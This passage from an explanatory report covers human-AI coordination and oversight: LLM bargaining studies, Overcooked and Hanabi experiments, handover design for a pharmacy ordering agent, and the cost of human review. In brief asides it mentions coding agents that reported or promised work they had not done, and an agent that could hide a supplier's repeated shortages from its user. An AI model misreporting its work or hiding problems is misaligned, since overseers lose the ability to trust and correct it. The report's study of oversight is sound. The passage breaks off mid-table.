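The buyer's share of the gain also fell, from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent, when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller. Across developers, bargaining habits could matter more than strength. When bargaining with copies of themselves, OpenAI's buyers averaged 40 per cent of the gain, Google's 50 and Alibaba's 70. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other developers' models. Hospitals and wholesalers should therefore test an agent in the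 role it will play, against models from several developers.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the largest influence on the division was how patient the instructions told each agent to be, which explained 90 per cent of the differences that the experiment's design produced. Anthropic, by contrast, found no clear benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively. The results are compatible because Liang and Xu's patience setting was a number that both agents knew and that affected their payoffs, while aggression was only a style. Liang and Xu also describe a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations, run by Vaccaro and colleagues, where the instructions people wrote for their agents were a central factor.

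### Why an agent would keep its word

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated trade made it worthwhile to keep an agreement and earn 1 point rather than break it and earn 1.5. But this works only if the partner can recognise an agent that broke an earlier agreement, and a company can restart its agent under a new name for almost nothing.

Let *p* again be the chance of another order, and *c* the cost of a new identity that buyers will trust. An agent that breaks every agreement pays *c* before each later order. The two strategies are then worth:

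```
Keep every agreement:                       1 / (1 − p)
Break each one, then take a new identity:   (1.5 − p × c) / (1 − p)
```

Keeping agreements pays more than breaking them only if *p* × *c* is above 0.5. When *p* is 0.9, *c*, the cost of a new identity, must be more than about 56% of the profit on an honest order. If new identities are free, the dishonest agent earns 15 in total and the honest one earns 10. Trading more often doesn't change which agent earns more, because it multiplies both totals by the same amount.

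Buyers can make it harder for dishonest sellers to start again under a new name by asking new sellers for a deposit, a licence or a trial period of small orders. These measures also burden honest newcomers, who cannot get started if buyers stop trusting new names altogether.

**Reputation** helps when a seller rarely meets the same buyer twice. Suppose again that *p* is 0.9, so a seller can expect nine more orders, each from a different buyer. An honest seller earns 10 in total. A seller that breaches once and keeps its name loses every later buyer who checks its record, but can cheat the rest. If a share *s* of buyers check, it earns 1.5 + 9 × 1.5 × (1 − *s*), which is less than 10 when *s* is above about 37 per cent.

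Reputation is also less reliable when agent identities are easy to create. A seller can create a hundred agents to praise its service, or a competitor can create them to complain, and ERC-8004 would preserve this false feedback just as it preserves true feedback. A good record may also become misleading when a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's name.

**Penalties** work even if the two sides never meet again, but the expected fine has to exceed the gain of 0.5 from a breach. If the buyer detects a breach and collects the fine only one time in four, the fine must be above 2, which is twice the profit on an honest order. An agent has no money of its own, so somebody must hold a deposit or collect from the company behind it. A fine has little effect if that company has disappeared or cannot pay.

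Bansal and colleagues used a static market in which agents could not learn from earlier dealings, so their results don't show whether reputation would make language-model agents more honest. The arithmetic does suggest that the consequences should fall on the company rather than its agent, because a licensed wholesaler can replace its agent in minutes but would need much longer to replace its licence, warehouse and customers. The hospital should therefore make the company liable for whatever its agents promise, and keep one record of the company's dealings across all its agents.

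## How people and artificial agents coordinate in experiments

Contracts and penalties can hold a company to its agent's promises, but the pharmacy's agent also has to work with the pharmacist, who has her own habits and changes them as she learns. Researchers study such human-agent pairs mostly in small games that give every pair the same task and a score. In the best-known games, both players want the same result.

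### Cooking with a partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that later researchers adapted. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. The game has five kitchen layouts that test different skills. In one, the cooks have to walk round a ring in the same direction or they block each other. In another, each cook has a separate room and neither can make and serve a soup alone.

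Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and other contests, but Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperative tasks. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent loses nothing when the opponent makes a mistake, whereas a mistake by a partner who shares its score hurts both. In one of their examples, an agent makes a choice that would earn the pair 8 points if the person responded in the best way, but the person responds differently and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

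To prepare agents for how people really behave, the team recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the players' next moves. They trained one model on half of the recordings for an agent to practise with, and another on the remaining half to serve as a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person during tests.

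The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher overall than agents that had trained with themselves or with a small population of other agents. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. One agent that had trained with itself used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

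The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out how to get good results from a partner that didn't adapt to them. For example, some agents would take only one route after picking up a soup, and people learned to stay out of the way.

It was unclear why the human model helped. The agent might have learned something about people, or it might just have become more robust because its practice partner was less predictable than a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

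### Training without any human games

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found strong support for the idea that training with varied partners is enough to prepare an agent to work with people. They used Fictitious Co-Play to train an agent with 32 partners, each in untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions.

In the trial, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Pairs with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soups than pairs with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred it to every other agent, although their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). Participants earned 10 cents per soup and an average bonus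 of $6.74, which implies about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

Before the trial, the team tested the agents with artificial partners in longer games. This table gives the average number of soups when the training partners included the less skilled versions and when they did not.

| Partner in the test | All three versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
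| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Differences in skill mattered more than the number of partners. An agent that practised with only four partners, each in all three versions, served 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for an agent that practised with 32 experts. This makes sense because people are often slow or new to a task. A pharmacy agent that has practised only with flawless users may do badly with a pharmacist in her first week.

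Strouse and colleagues confirmed that practising with a human model works better than self-play. Their result also suggests that human recordings are unnecessary in this game. The comparison has some limits because they rebuilt the game and trained their human model on 12,000 time steps per kitchen, rather than the earlier study's 18,000, although they noticed no difference in the model's performance. They suggest combining both approaches.

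Training an agent with partners of varied skill doesn't prepare it for people with varied preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had tried to earn points efficiently, so it had never trained with anyone who had other preferences. The pharmacist could have the same trouble if she pays more for a brand that her patients tolerate and her agent keeps switching to the cheapest one.

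Other researchers have tried varying the partners' conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with a method called CoMeDi scored significantly above the 3.25 points that people averaged with an expert human partner. The result comes from one kitchen and is only just significant (p = 0.045).

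### Hanabi and the partner people dislike

Both players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, but players in Hanabi, the card game from the Other-Play experiments, can't see their own cards and depend on a partner's hints. The team starts with eight hint tokens. A player can use one to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and can regain one by discarding a card. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, experienced players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. For example, a hint about a red card may also mean that the partner should play it now.

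*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI agents as partners for human players. One, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer. The other was trained with Other-Play, a method designed to help agents play with unfamiliar partners. The 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

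Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. The contrast between scores and preferences was greatest among the three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference on the scale.

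The 19 experts rated the Other-Play agent lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with the Other-Play agent because they had given up trying to work with it, so a low workload does not always indicate good teamwork.

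With 29 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in scores. It is better evidence that people can dislike a partner that helps them win. A pharmacist who dislikes her agent might stop using it, even if it orders well.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the analysis used only the last three games of each set. One agent made random moves. With that agent excluded, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

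An agent's average score with unfamiliar artificial partners predicted even less, with a nonsignificant correlation of 0.05. The two agents that did best on this measure, one of them the Other-Play agent, got low ratings from people. Developers who test agents only with other agents can therefore choose one that people don't like working with.

Obvious mistakes seem particularly harmful. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card it should know is playable. This estimate may be unreliable, because none of the agents except the random one made this mistake more than about 0.5 per cent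 of the time.

In this larger trial, SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. The researchers say this supports their earlier result, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which teaches an agent to act on what the cards and hints show instead of on private conventions. The larger trial therefore supports the finding that people don't judge a partner mainly by the score, but undermines the idea that they prefer agents with hand-written rules to agents that learn.

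In a more recent trial, reported in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games with a rule-based agent called Piers, two with a learned agent that had practised with Piers and, for comparison, two with another person. The researchers combined data from these games with two other studies, covering 409 people in all, to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and whether the pair feels like a team. Researchers have often chosen their own questions, so standard questionnaires would make such trials easier to compare.

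### A common test with artificial people

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides agents that stand in for human players of the card game Hanabi. Any research team can test against these agents, which were built from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live.

The team first trained networks to imitate the players. Imitation alone was fragile, because a network that reached a situation missing from the recordings often made a series of mistakes. One of the three-player imitators scored zero in 76 per cent of its games. The team then let the networks practise with copies of themselves, but penalised them for moving away from human play:

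```
training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from playing the game
                + λ × difference from the imitation model
```

The difference is between the probabilities that the two models give to each possible move. With λ at 1 the network would only imitate, and with λ at 0 it could develop its own conventions. Values in between produced proxies that almost never scored zero.

Several checks suggest that the proxies still play like the people in the recordings. In games they had not seen, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models' did. They gave hints on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 per cent for people.

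Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. A team must register its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, so it can't adjust its agent to these particular proxies by trial and error. The researchers also released only 3,079 of the recorded games, about 2 per cent, because they want methods that can learn from a little human data. Large collections are rare outside popular games. A hospital, for instance, might have records of only a few hundred unusual orders.

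These are the average scores of the first agents tested, out of 25:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Practice with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then practice close to human play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
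| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of human conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without one | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Imitation only | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The proxies with each other | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Off-Belief Learning won the two-player game without using any human recordings. Pure imitation predicted people's moves better but came last in both games, so predicting what a person will do is evidently a different skill from working well with that person.

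More human data would have helped, though. When the researchers gave the second method in the table all the recordings, its score rose to 22.6 with two players and 18.8 with three. That version had an advantage because it learned from the same games as the proxies.

Some of the averages come from very uneven results. In this version of Hanabi, three mistakes reduce the score to zero, so a pair tends either to do well or to get nothing. Other-Play averaged 13.9 with two players, but its median was 19. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi, scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. The team tested it on only 100 games per setting, and newer models may do much better.

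Fictitious Co-Play, the best method with people in Overcooked, did poorly in Hanabi. The team trained only one such agent for each version of the game, so this isn't a strong test of the method. One possible explanation is that much of the difference between partners in Overcooked is in skill, while Hanabi partners also differ in what they mean by a hint.

### What a human proxy can stand in for

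In Overcooked experiments by Carroll and colleagues and by Strouse and colleagues, the agent that scored best with a proxy also scored best with real participants. Researchers can therefore use proxies to rule out weak agents before testing with people. Proxies are less reliable for judging how large an agent's advantage will be, since the advantage in Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study shrank when real people replaced the proxy.

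One reason is that people learn from one game to the next. In the 2021 Hanabi trial, scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first. A Hanabi proxy can react to earlier moves in the same game, but its network is fixed and it retains nothing between games. A person might notice after a week that an agent always asks about delivery times before prices, but such a proxy never would. An agent with odd but easily learned habits will therefore look worse when tested with a proxy than it would in daily use.

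Learning also complicates trials with people. In *CooT* (2025), another Overcooked study, each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, 21 games in all. Participants gain practice with each game, so researchers have to vary the order of the agents or the later ones will seem better.

People also get tired and give up. Sessions in the 2021 trial lasted up to two and a half hours, and some participants lost faith in an agent after it ignored several hints. A proxy plays the same way no matter how many games it has played. It has no expectations of its partner, so it can provide a score but not a preference, and the Hanabi trials show that scores are a poor substitute for preferences.

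Finally, a proxy represents only the people in its data. Players on hanab.live follow a shared set of written strategies, the H-Group conventions, though they mix and adapt them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) warns that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any collection of finished games. In the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, the lowest score is 13 and the median is 24. Their proxies are therefore good stand-ins for successful, practised players but probably not for beginners. The researchers say that people still need to play with the proxies directly to validate them.

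### Which shared-goal results have held up

| Finding | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Practice with a human model beats self-play | Held with people in two Overcooked trials by different teams |
| Practice with a population beats self-play | Depends on the population: it did not help with three agents but did with 32 |
| Fictitious Co-Play beats practice with a human model | Held with people in Overcooked, but not with proxies in two-player Hanabi |
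| A higher score does not ensure that people prefer an agent | Held in two Hanabi trials by the same team |
| People prefer a rule-based agent to a learned one | Clear in 2021, but not in 2025, when some learned agents were among the favourites |

The finding that a higher score does not ensure preference may conflict with common sense less than it seems to, because the two can still go together. In an Overcooked trial, the agent that served the most soups was also the favourite. But when two agents in that trial served about equally many soups, people significantly preferred the one that had practised with a human model.

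The stakes were low in all these trials. Strouse and colleagues paid 10 cents a soup, and the 2025 Hanabi trial paid $1 for each point of a person's average score. Neither varied the rate, so we can't tell from them whether people would tolerate a strange but effective partner if more depended on the result. A pharmacist might forgive odd behaviour from an agent that prevents shortages, or she might be less forgiving because a mistake could harm a patient.

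### When one side can take advantage of the other

The pharmacist and her own agent are working toward the same delivery, but her interests may conflict with those of another hospital's agent. Suppose she and the other agent are both trying to book a wholesaler's only morning delivery slot each week. The morning slot is worth 3 points and the afternoon slot 1, and if both insist on the morning, neither gets a delivery. If they take turns, each side averages 2 points a week.

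If the pharmacist always insists on the morning, her result depends on the agent. An agent that always gives way lets her earn 3 every week. An agent that insists on its own turns leaves her with 3 in one week and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5. If *q* is the probability that the agent always gives way, insisting pays more than taking turns when:

```
3q + 1.5(1 − q) > 2,   so   q > 1/3
```

Her beliefs about the agent can therefore matter as much as the payoffs. If she thinks machines are built to be accommodating, she has a reason to insist. She could also insist once to see what happens, and she would lose 1 point if the agent stood firm.

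*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* studies people and a robot in a similar game, the Block Dilemma, over 15 rounds. The squares are the better share, and the players can cooperate efficiently by alternating who gets the squares and who gets the triangles. The robot runs an algorithm called S#, which computes a set of strategies and learns from experience which to follow. One is the best response to what the partner has done so far, and another secures the highest payoff the robot can guarantee itself. In others, the robot proposes a compromise, such as taking turns, and punishes a partner who departs from it, which makes the robot harder to exploit than one that always gives way.

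The person still has to understand the offer. If the robot gives up the squares once, it may be proposing to take turns, or it may just be weak. People usually settle such questions with cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that do not directly affect payoffs. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) let players exchange messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. Earlier algorithms for repeated games could not produce or respond to such messages.

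Cheap talk can't make a promise credible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is more useful when players meet repeatedly. If the robot says it will take turns, the person can check in the next round whether it does. *Cooperating with machines* therefore requires a machine's messages to match its actions, to be understandable to people, and to come from a mechanism that works in any game. The first requirement may be the hardest for agents built on language models. They can write any message, and in the programming tests described earlier, some promised work that never appeared in the finished program.

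### When people know the partner is a machine

People seem to cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which machines induced people to cooperate over repeated rounds while the people were unsure whether their partner was human. When people know, they cooperate significantly less with machines than with other people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied this effect of disclosure in 2019.

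Results from experiments that disguised the machines are a poor guide to trade between companies, because the wholesaler's staff will usually know they are dealing with an agent. Their records should show that an agent placed the order and on whose authority. A company that hid the machine to get better treatment would also lose that benefit as soon as somebody found out.

People take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person, an effect called algorithm exploitation that Karpus and colleagues described in 2021. The experiments suggest that many people hold back from exploiting a human partner who always gives way and hold back less when the partner is a machine, whereas a purely selfish player would exploit either one.

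The 2025 study, however, concludes that algorithm exploitation "is not a cross-cultural phenomenon". It found that people in different countries treat artificial agents differently in actual games, whereas earlier evidence came mostly from surveys and imagined situations. Developers who test an agent with people in only one country could therefore misjudge how firmly it needs to bargain in another.

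Machines can also improve cooperation among the people around them. The same study cites experiments in which adding a bot to a group of two or more people helped the people coordinate. Unlike a trading partner, the bot can help without winning anyone's trust in a bargain. For instance, an agent can remind two pharmacists whose turn it is for the morning slot without competing for a slot itself.

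## Sharing work and control between people and agents

People in the laboratory games had one task on the screen and a score at the end. The pharmacist, by contrast, starts an order, leaves her agent to work on it for hours, and comes back when something has changed, often in the middle of other work. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements for such joint work on how people coordinate with each other. The parties must agree, often without saying so, to work together. They must also maintain common ground, be able to predict each other, and be open to direction from each other.

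Common ground is what the parties know, and know that they all know, about their joint task. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still phoned one of his staff, because he couldn't tell whether that person had seen it. Similarly, if the agent's dashboard shows a notice that the usual tablets have run out, that is not common ground until the agent has some sign that the pharmacist has read it. She has to keep the agent informed too. If a ward moves its patients to a lower dose and nobody tells the agent, it will keep ordering the old strength.

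Klein and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps adapting to its user may become harder to predict, which makes the user less willing to adapt to it. Suppose the agent stops asking about changes of brand because the pharmacist approved the last three. She can no longer assume that she is getting the usual brand when the agent doesn't ask. Always asking would be less sophisticated but would make the agent easier to work with. The agent also needs to predict her, at least well enough not to send a question with a ten-minute deadline while she is on a ward round.

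Being open to direction means one party can change what the other is doing as conditions change. Klein and colleagues recommend using policies, which are rules that people can alter while the system is running, without changing its code. If a manufacturer recalls a batch, the pharmacist should be able to block that manufacturer immediately, even in orders already under way.

A party that agrees to work with others also agrees to say so if it can't do its share. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such an agreement. Agents can now describe their goals and difficulties in plain language, but these descriptions may be false, as when the coding agents reported work they hadn't done.

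### Who starts, who asks and who can stop

These requirements leave the hospital with five design choices. The settings here are one reasonable starting point for the pharmacy.

| Choice | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Who starts | The agent starts routine orders when stock falls to a set level. The pharmacist starts unusual ones. |
| When the agent asks | Before a change of brand, an order above the spending limit, or anything it can't undo |
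| What it shows | The proposed order, what it has checked and what it couldn't find out |
| Who can stop it | The pharmacist or the colleague covering for her, at any time |
| How work comes back | The agent reads the current state of the order and confirms its next step before it continues |

Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for agents that use a web browser, has several of these controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying museum tickets. The user can edit the plan so that the agent buys from the museums' own websites, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the payment before it goes through.

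An agent that asks too little can cause trouble even when its decision is right. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines a delegation failure as an agent departing from what its user expected of it, so buying a good substitute without asking would count. Asking too much is also a problem, because every question interrupts the pharmacist's other work.

Sometimes the agent should interrupt the person. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game where people steered a robot across a frozen lake. Both the person and the robot had incomplete and partly wrong information about which squares were slippery. The robot could carry out the person's move, refuse it, or take control and make a different one. The person could then accept or oppose what the robot did.

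The robot estimated how likely each person was to go along with it. In a simplified version, it might start as if it had already seen one acceptance and one refusal. After three real acceptances and one real refusal, its estimate would be (1 + 3)/(2 + 4), or 67 per cent. In two experiments, with 30 and 28 people, team performance varied with the robot's style of intervening, and adapting to each person improved performance and trust. A pharmacy agent could use this method to choose when and how to warn, but should not use it to decide whether to mention a dangerous order, because a person who has dismissed earlier warnings still needs to hear a correct one.

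Taking over is hardest for a person who didn't know there was a problem. Klein and colleagues describe autopilots that compensate for ice on a wing without showing it, until they near their limits and the crew has to take control unprepared. A pharmacy's ordering agent could similarly hide a wholesaler's repeated shortages by making small purchases elsewhere. The pharmacist would learn of the shortages only when the other sources ran out too. The agent needs to tell her about the pattern earlier, even though it has solved every case so far.

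### A handover message for the substitute order

When the wholesaler offers a substitute for €5,400, the agent has to hand the decision to the pharmacist. A good message might look like this:

```
DECISION NEEDED BY 14:00 TODAY, WEDNESDAY 7 OCTOBER
Substitute tablets for €5,400, which is €400 above your limit

What changed   The wholesaler has run out of the usual tablets
               (200 boxes at €22, €4,400 in total).
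Proposal       200 boxes of 28 tablets (5,600 tablets) from
               Manufacturer B. Same drug and strength, €27 a box,
               including tax and delivery.
               Delivery by 17:00 on Friday 9 October.
Checked        Strength and pack size match the catalogue.
               Manufacturer B is not the one in the coating note.
Not checked    What Manufacturer B's coating contains.
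               Prices at other wholesalers.
Your options   A. Approve this order only. Your limit stays €5,000.
               B. Buy 185 boxes for €4,995.
               C. Refuse. The agent will ask other wholesalers.
If no reply    The agent orders nothing and the offer ends at 14:00.
               At normal use, stock runs out on Monday 12 October.
Evidence       Wholesaler's offer | Catalogue entry | Coating note
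```

The first two lines give the deadline and the reason for asking, so the pharmacist can decide whether to read the rest now. "What changed" includes the original price because she may not remember an order she set up yesterday. The proposal gives the quantity in both tablets and boxes to avoid the ambiguity that caused problems with earlier orders.

Designers are most likely to leave out the list of what the agent has not checked. People who tested other displays for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One complained that two of the displays suggested confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". In this order, the unknown coating may matter more than the extra €400, and the pharmacist can phone the manufacturer to ask about it.

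Option A limits her approval to a single purchase. Option B fits within the limit, but the agent still has to ask because the brand is different. The line about not replying is there so she knows what will happen if she doesn't answer. Ordering nothing is a safe default for the budget, but by Monday it would put patients at risk.

The evidence links lead to the original documents because an agent's summary can be wrong. According to the log in one Magentic-UI test, the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, although the basket contained only two.

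Once she answers, the agent should place the order and send back the order number and total. If she phones the wholesaler instead, the software has to lock the order so that the agent doesn't buy another 200 boxes. When she returns control, the agent should start from what she agreed on the phone, not its old plan.

### What review costs

The pharmacist could also review orders that the agent doesn't ask about. Suppose 8 of every 100 orders are wrong, she needs two minutes to read one, and she catches 75 per cent of the errors in the orders she reads. Software flags 20 of the orders as suspicious, and these contain 6 of the 8 errors.

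| | Read all 100 orders | Read the 20 flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 200 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Errors she sees | 8 | 6 |
| Errors she catches on average | 6 | 4.5 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 3.5 |
| Minutes per error caught | 33 | 9 |

Reading the other 80 orders takes 160 minutes and catches only 1.5 more errors, or one for every 107 minutes. That is too much time to spend finding late deliveries, but well worth it if the errors could poison somebody. So she might read every order for high-risk medicines and only the flagged orders for everything else.

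The comparison also assumes that she reads the hundredth order as carefully as the first. If reading everything lowered her catch rate below 56 per cent, she would catch fewer than 4.5 errors and would do better reading only the flagged orders. But the flags have to be accurate, because twenty orders picked at random would contain 1.6 errors on average, and she would catch 1.2 of them.

A catch rate of 75 per cent may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. At the combined rate of 39 per cent, the pharmacist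 would catch about three of the eight wrong orders by reading all 100.

Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect, so asking reviewers whether they are certain is a weak safeguard. Time spent was a better sign. People took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but people with more experience of using agents did no better than others.

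A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

Better displays have so far improved the speed of people's checks on agents' work more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with it and 73 per cent with the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a trial of that size. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. In an earlier test, people often accepted a wrong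 answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, so showing its reasoning neatly can make review worse.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and several other recent works warn that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A pharmacist who has ordered the same medicines for years may catch more errors than these experiments suggest. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring the reviewer's success rate, or at least stating it as an assumption. The hospital could measure it by mixing some deliberately wrong orders into a test queue that isn't connected to the wholesaler.

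Agents that seem equally good can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a READY result in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For 100 orders that each take two minutes to review, that is about 78 minutes of work compared with 59.

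### When a combination beats the better party alone

Review is worthwhile only if the person and the system do better together than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations of individual scores and corrected for small samples.

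The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI system, with a g of −0.23. The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the system, adding it produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the difference:

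| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the system, while people who are worse than the system overrule it at the wrong times. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

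Those experiments mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers they included barely overlap with the earlier set but show the same pattern. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI system by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some of the data may be wrong.

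The new analysis also found better results when the person and the system handled different parts of a task. This supports an idea from the 2024 paper, in which only three experiments had divided the work in advance, but it doesn't prove it, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. For the pharmacy, the finding suggests letting software compare prices and check totals without asking the pharmacist to redo the sums, and leaving the judgement about patients to her. The hospital may still want her to approve some orders that the agent would get right more often than she would, because she answers for them.

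### Working with an agent that can act

In most of these experiments, the AI system only gave advice. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied one that could do the work itself. They randomly assigned people to work with a human or a GPT-4o agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. Both partners could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages, but only people could submit an advertisement. The paper's latest revision, from October 2026, covers 2,234 participants.

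People with an agent produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, at about 5.8 each compared with about 3.8. A human pair still produced more in total than one person with an agent. Independent raters scored the agent teams' text higher and their images lower. The agent teams' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or viewing time.

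Participants working with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than those working with a person, more of them about the task, and made 73 per cent fewer edits of their own. With an agent, more messages about the task went with better advertisements, while friendly conversation went with worse ones. In human pairs, friendly conversation went with higher output. The researchers didn't assign these styles of messaging at random, so shorter, more direct messages might not improve an agent's work.

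Some jobs also need the person to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a telephone company's support desk, where the agent can change a customer's account but only the customer can change the settings on the phone. For example, the agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode and report what happens. In the pharmacy, the agent may similarly need the pharmacist to count the boxes on a shelf.

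The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the agent controlled everything, including the phone. Having to guide a user lowered the success rate by 18 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 25 per cent for o4-mini. A language model simulated the users, and it made mistakes in 16 per cent of the conversations that people checked. Newer agents may do much better. The result still shows that an agent able to solve a problem itself can fail to guide a person through the steps.

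These findings seem to conflict until one looks at the task and what each study used for comparison.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Result for person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
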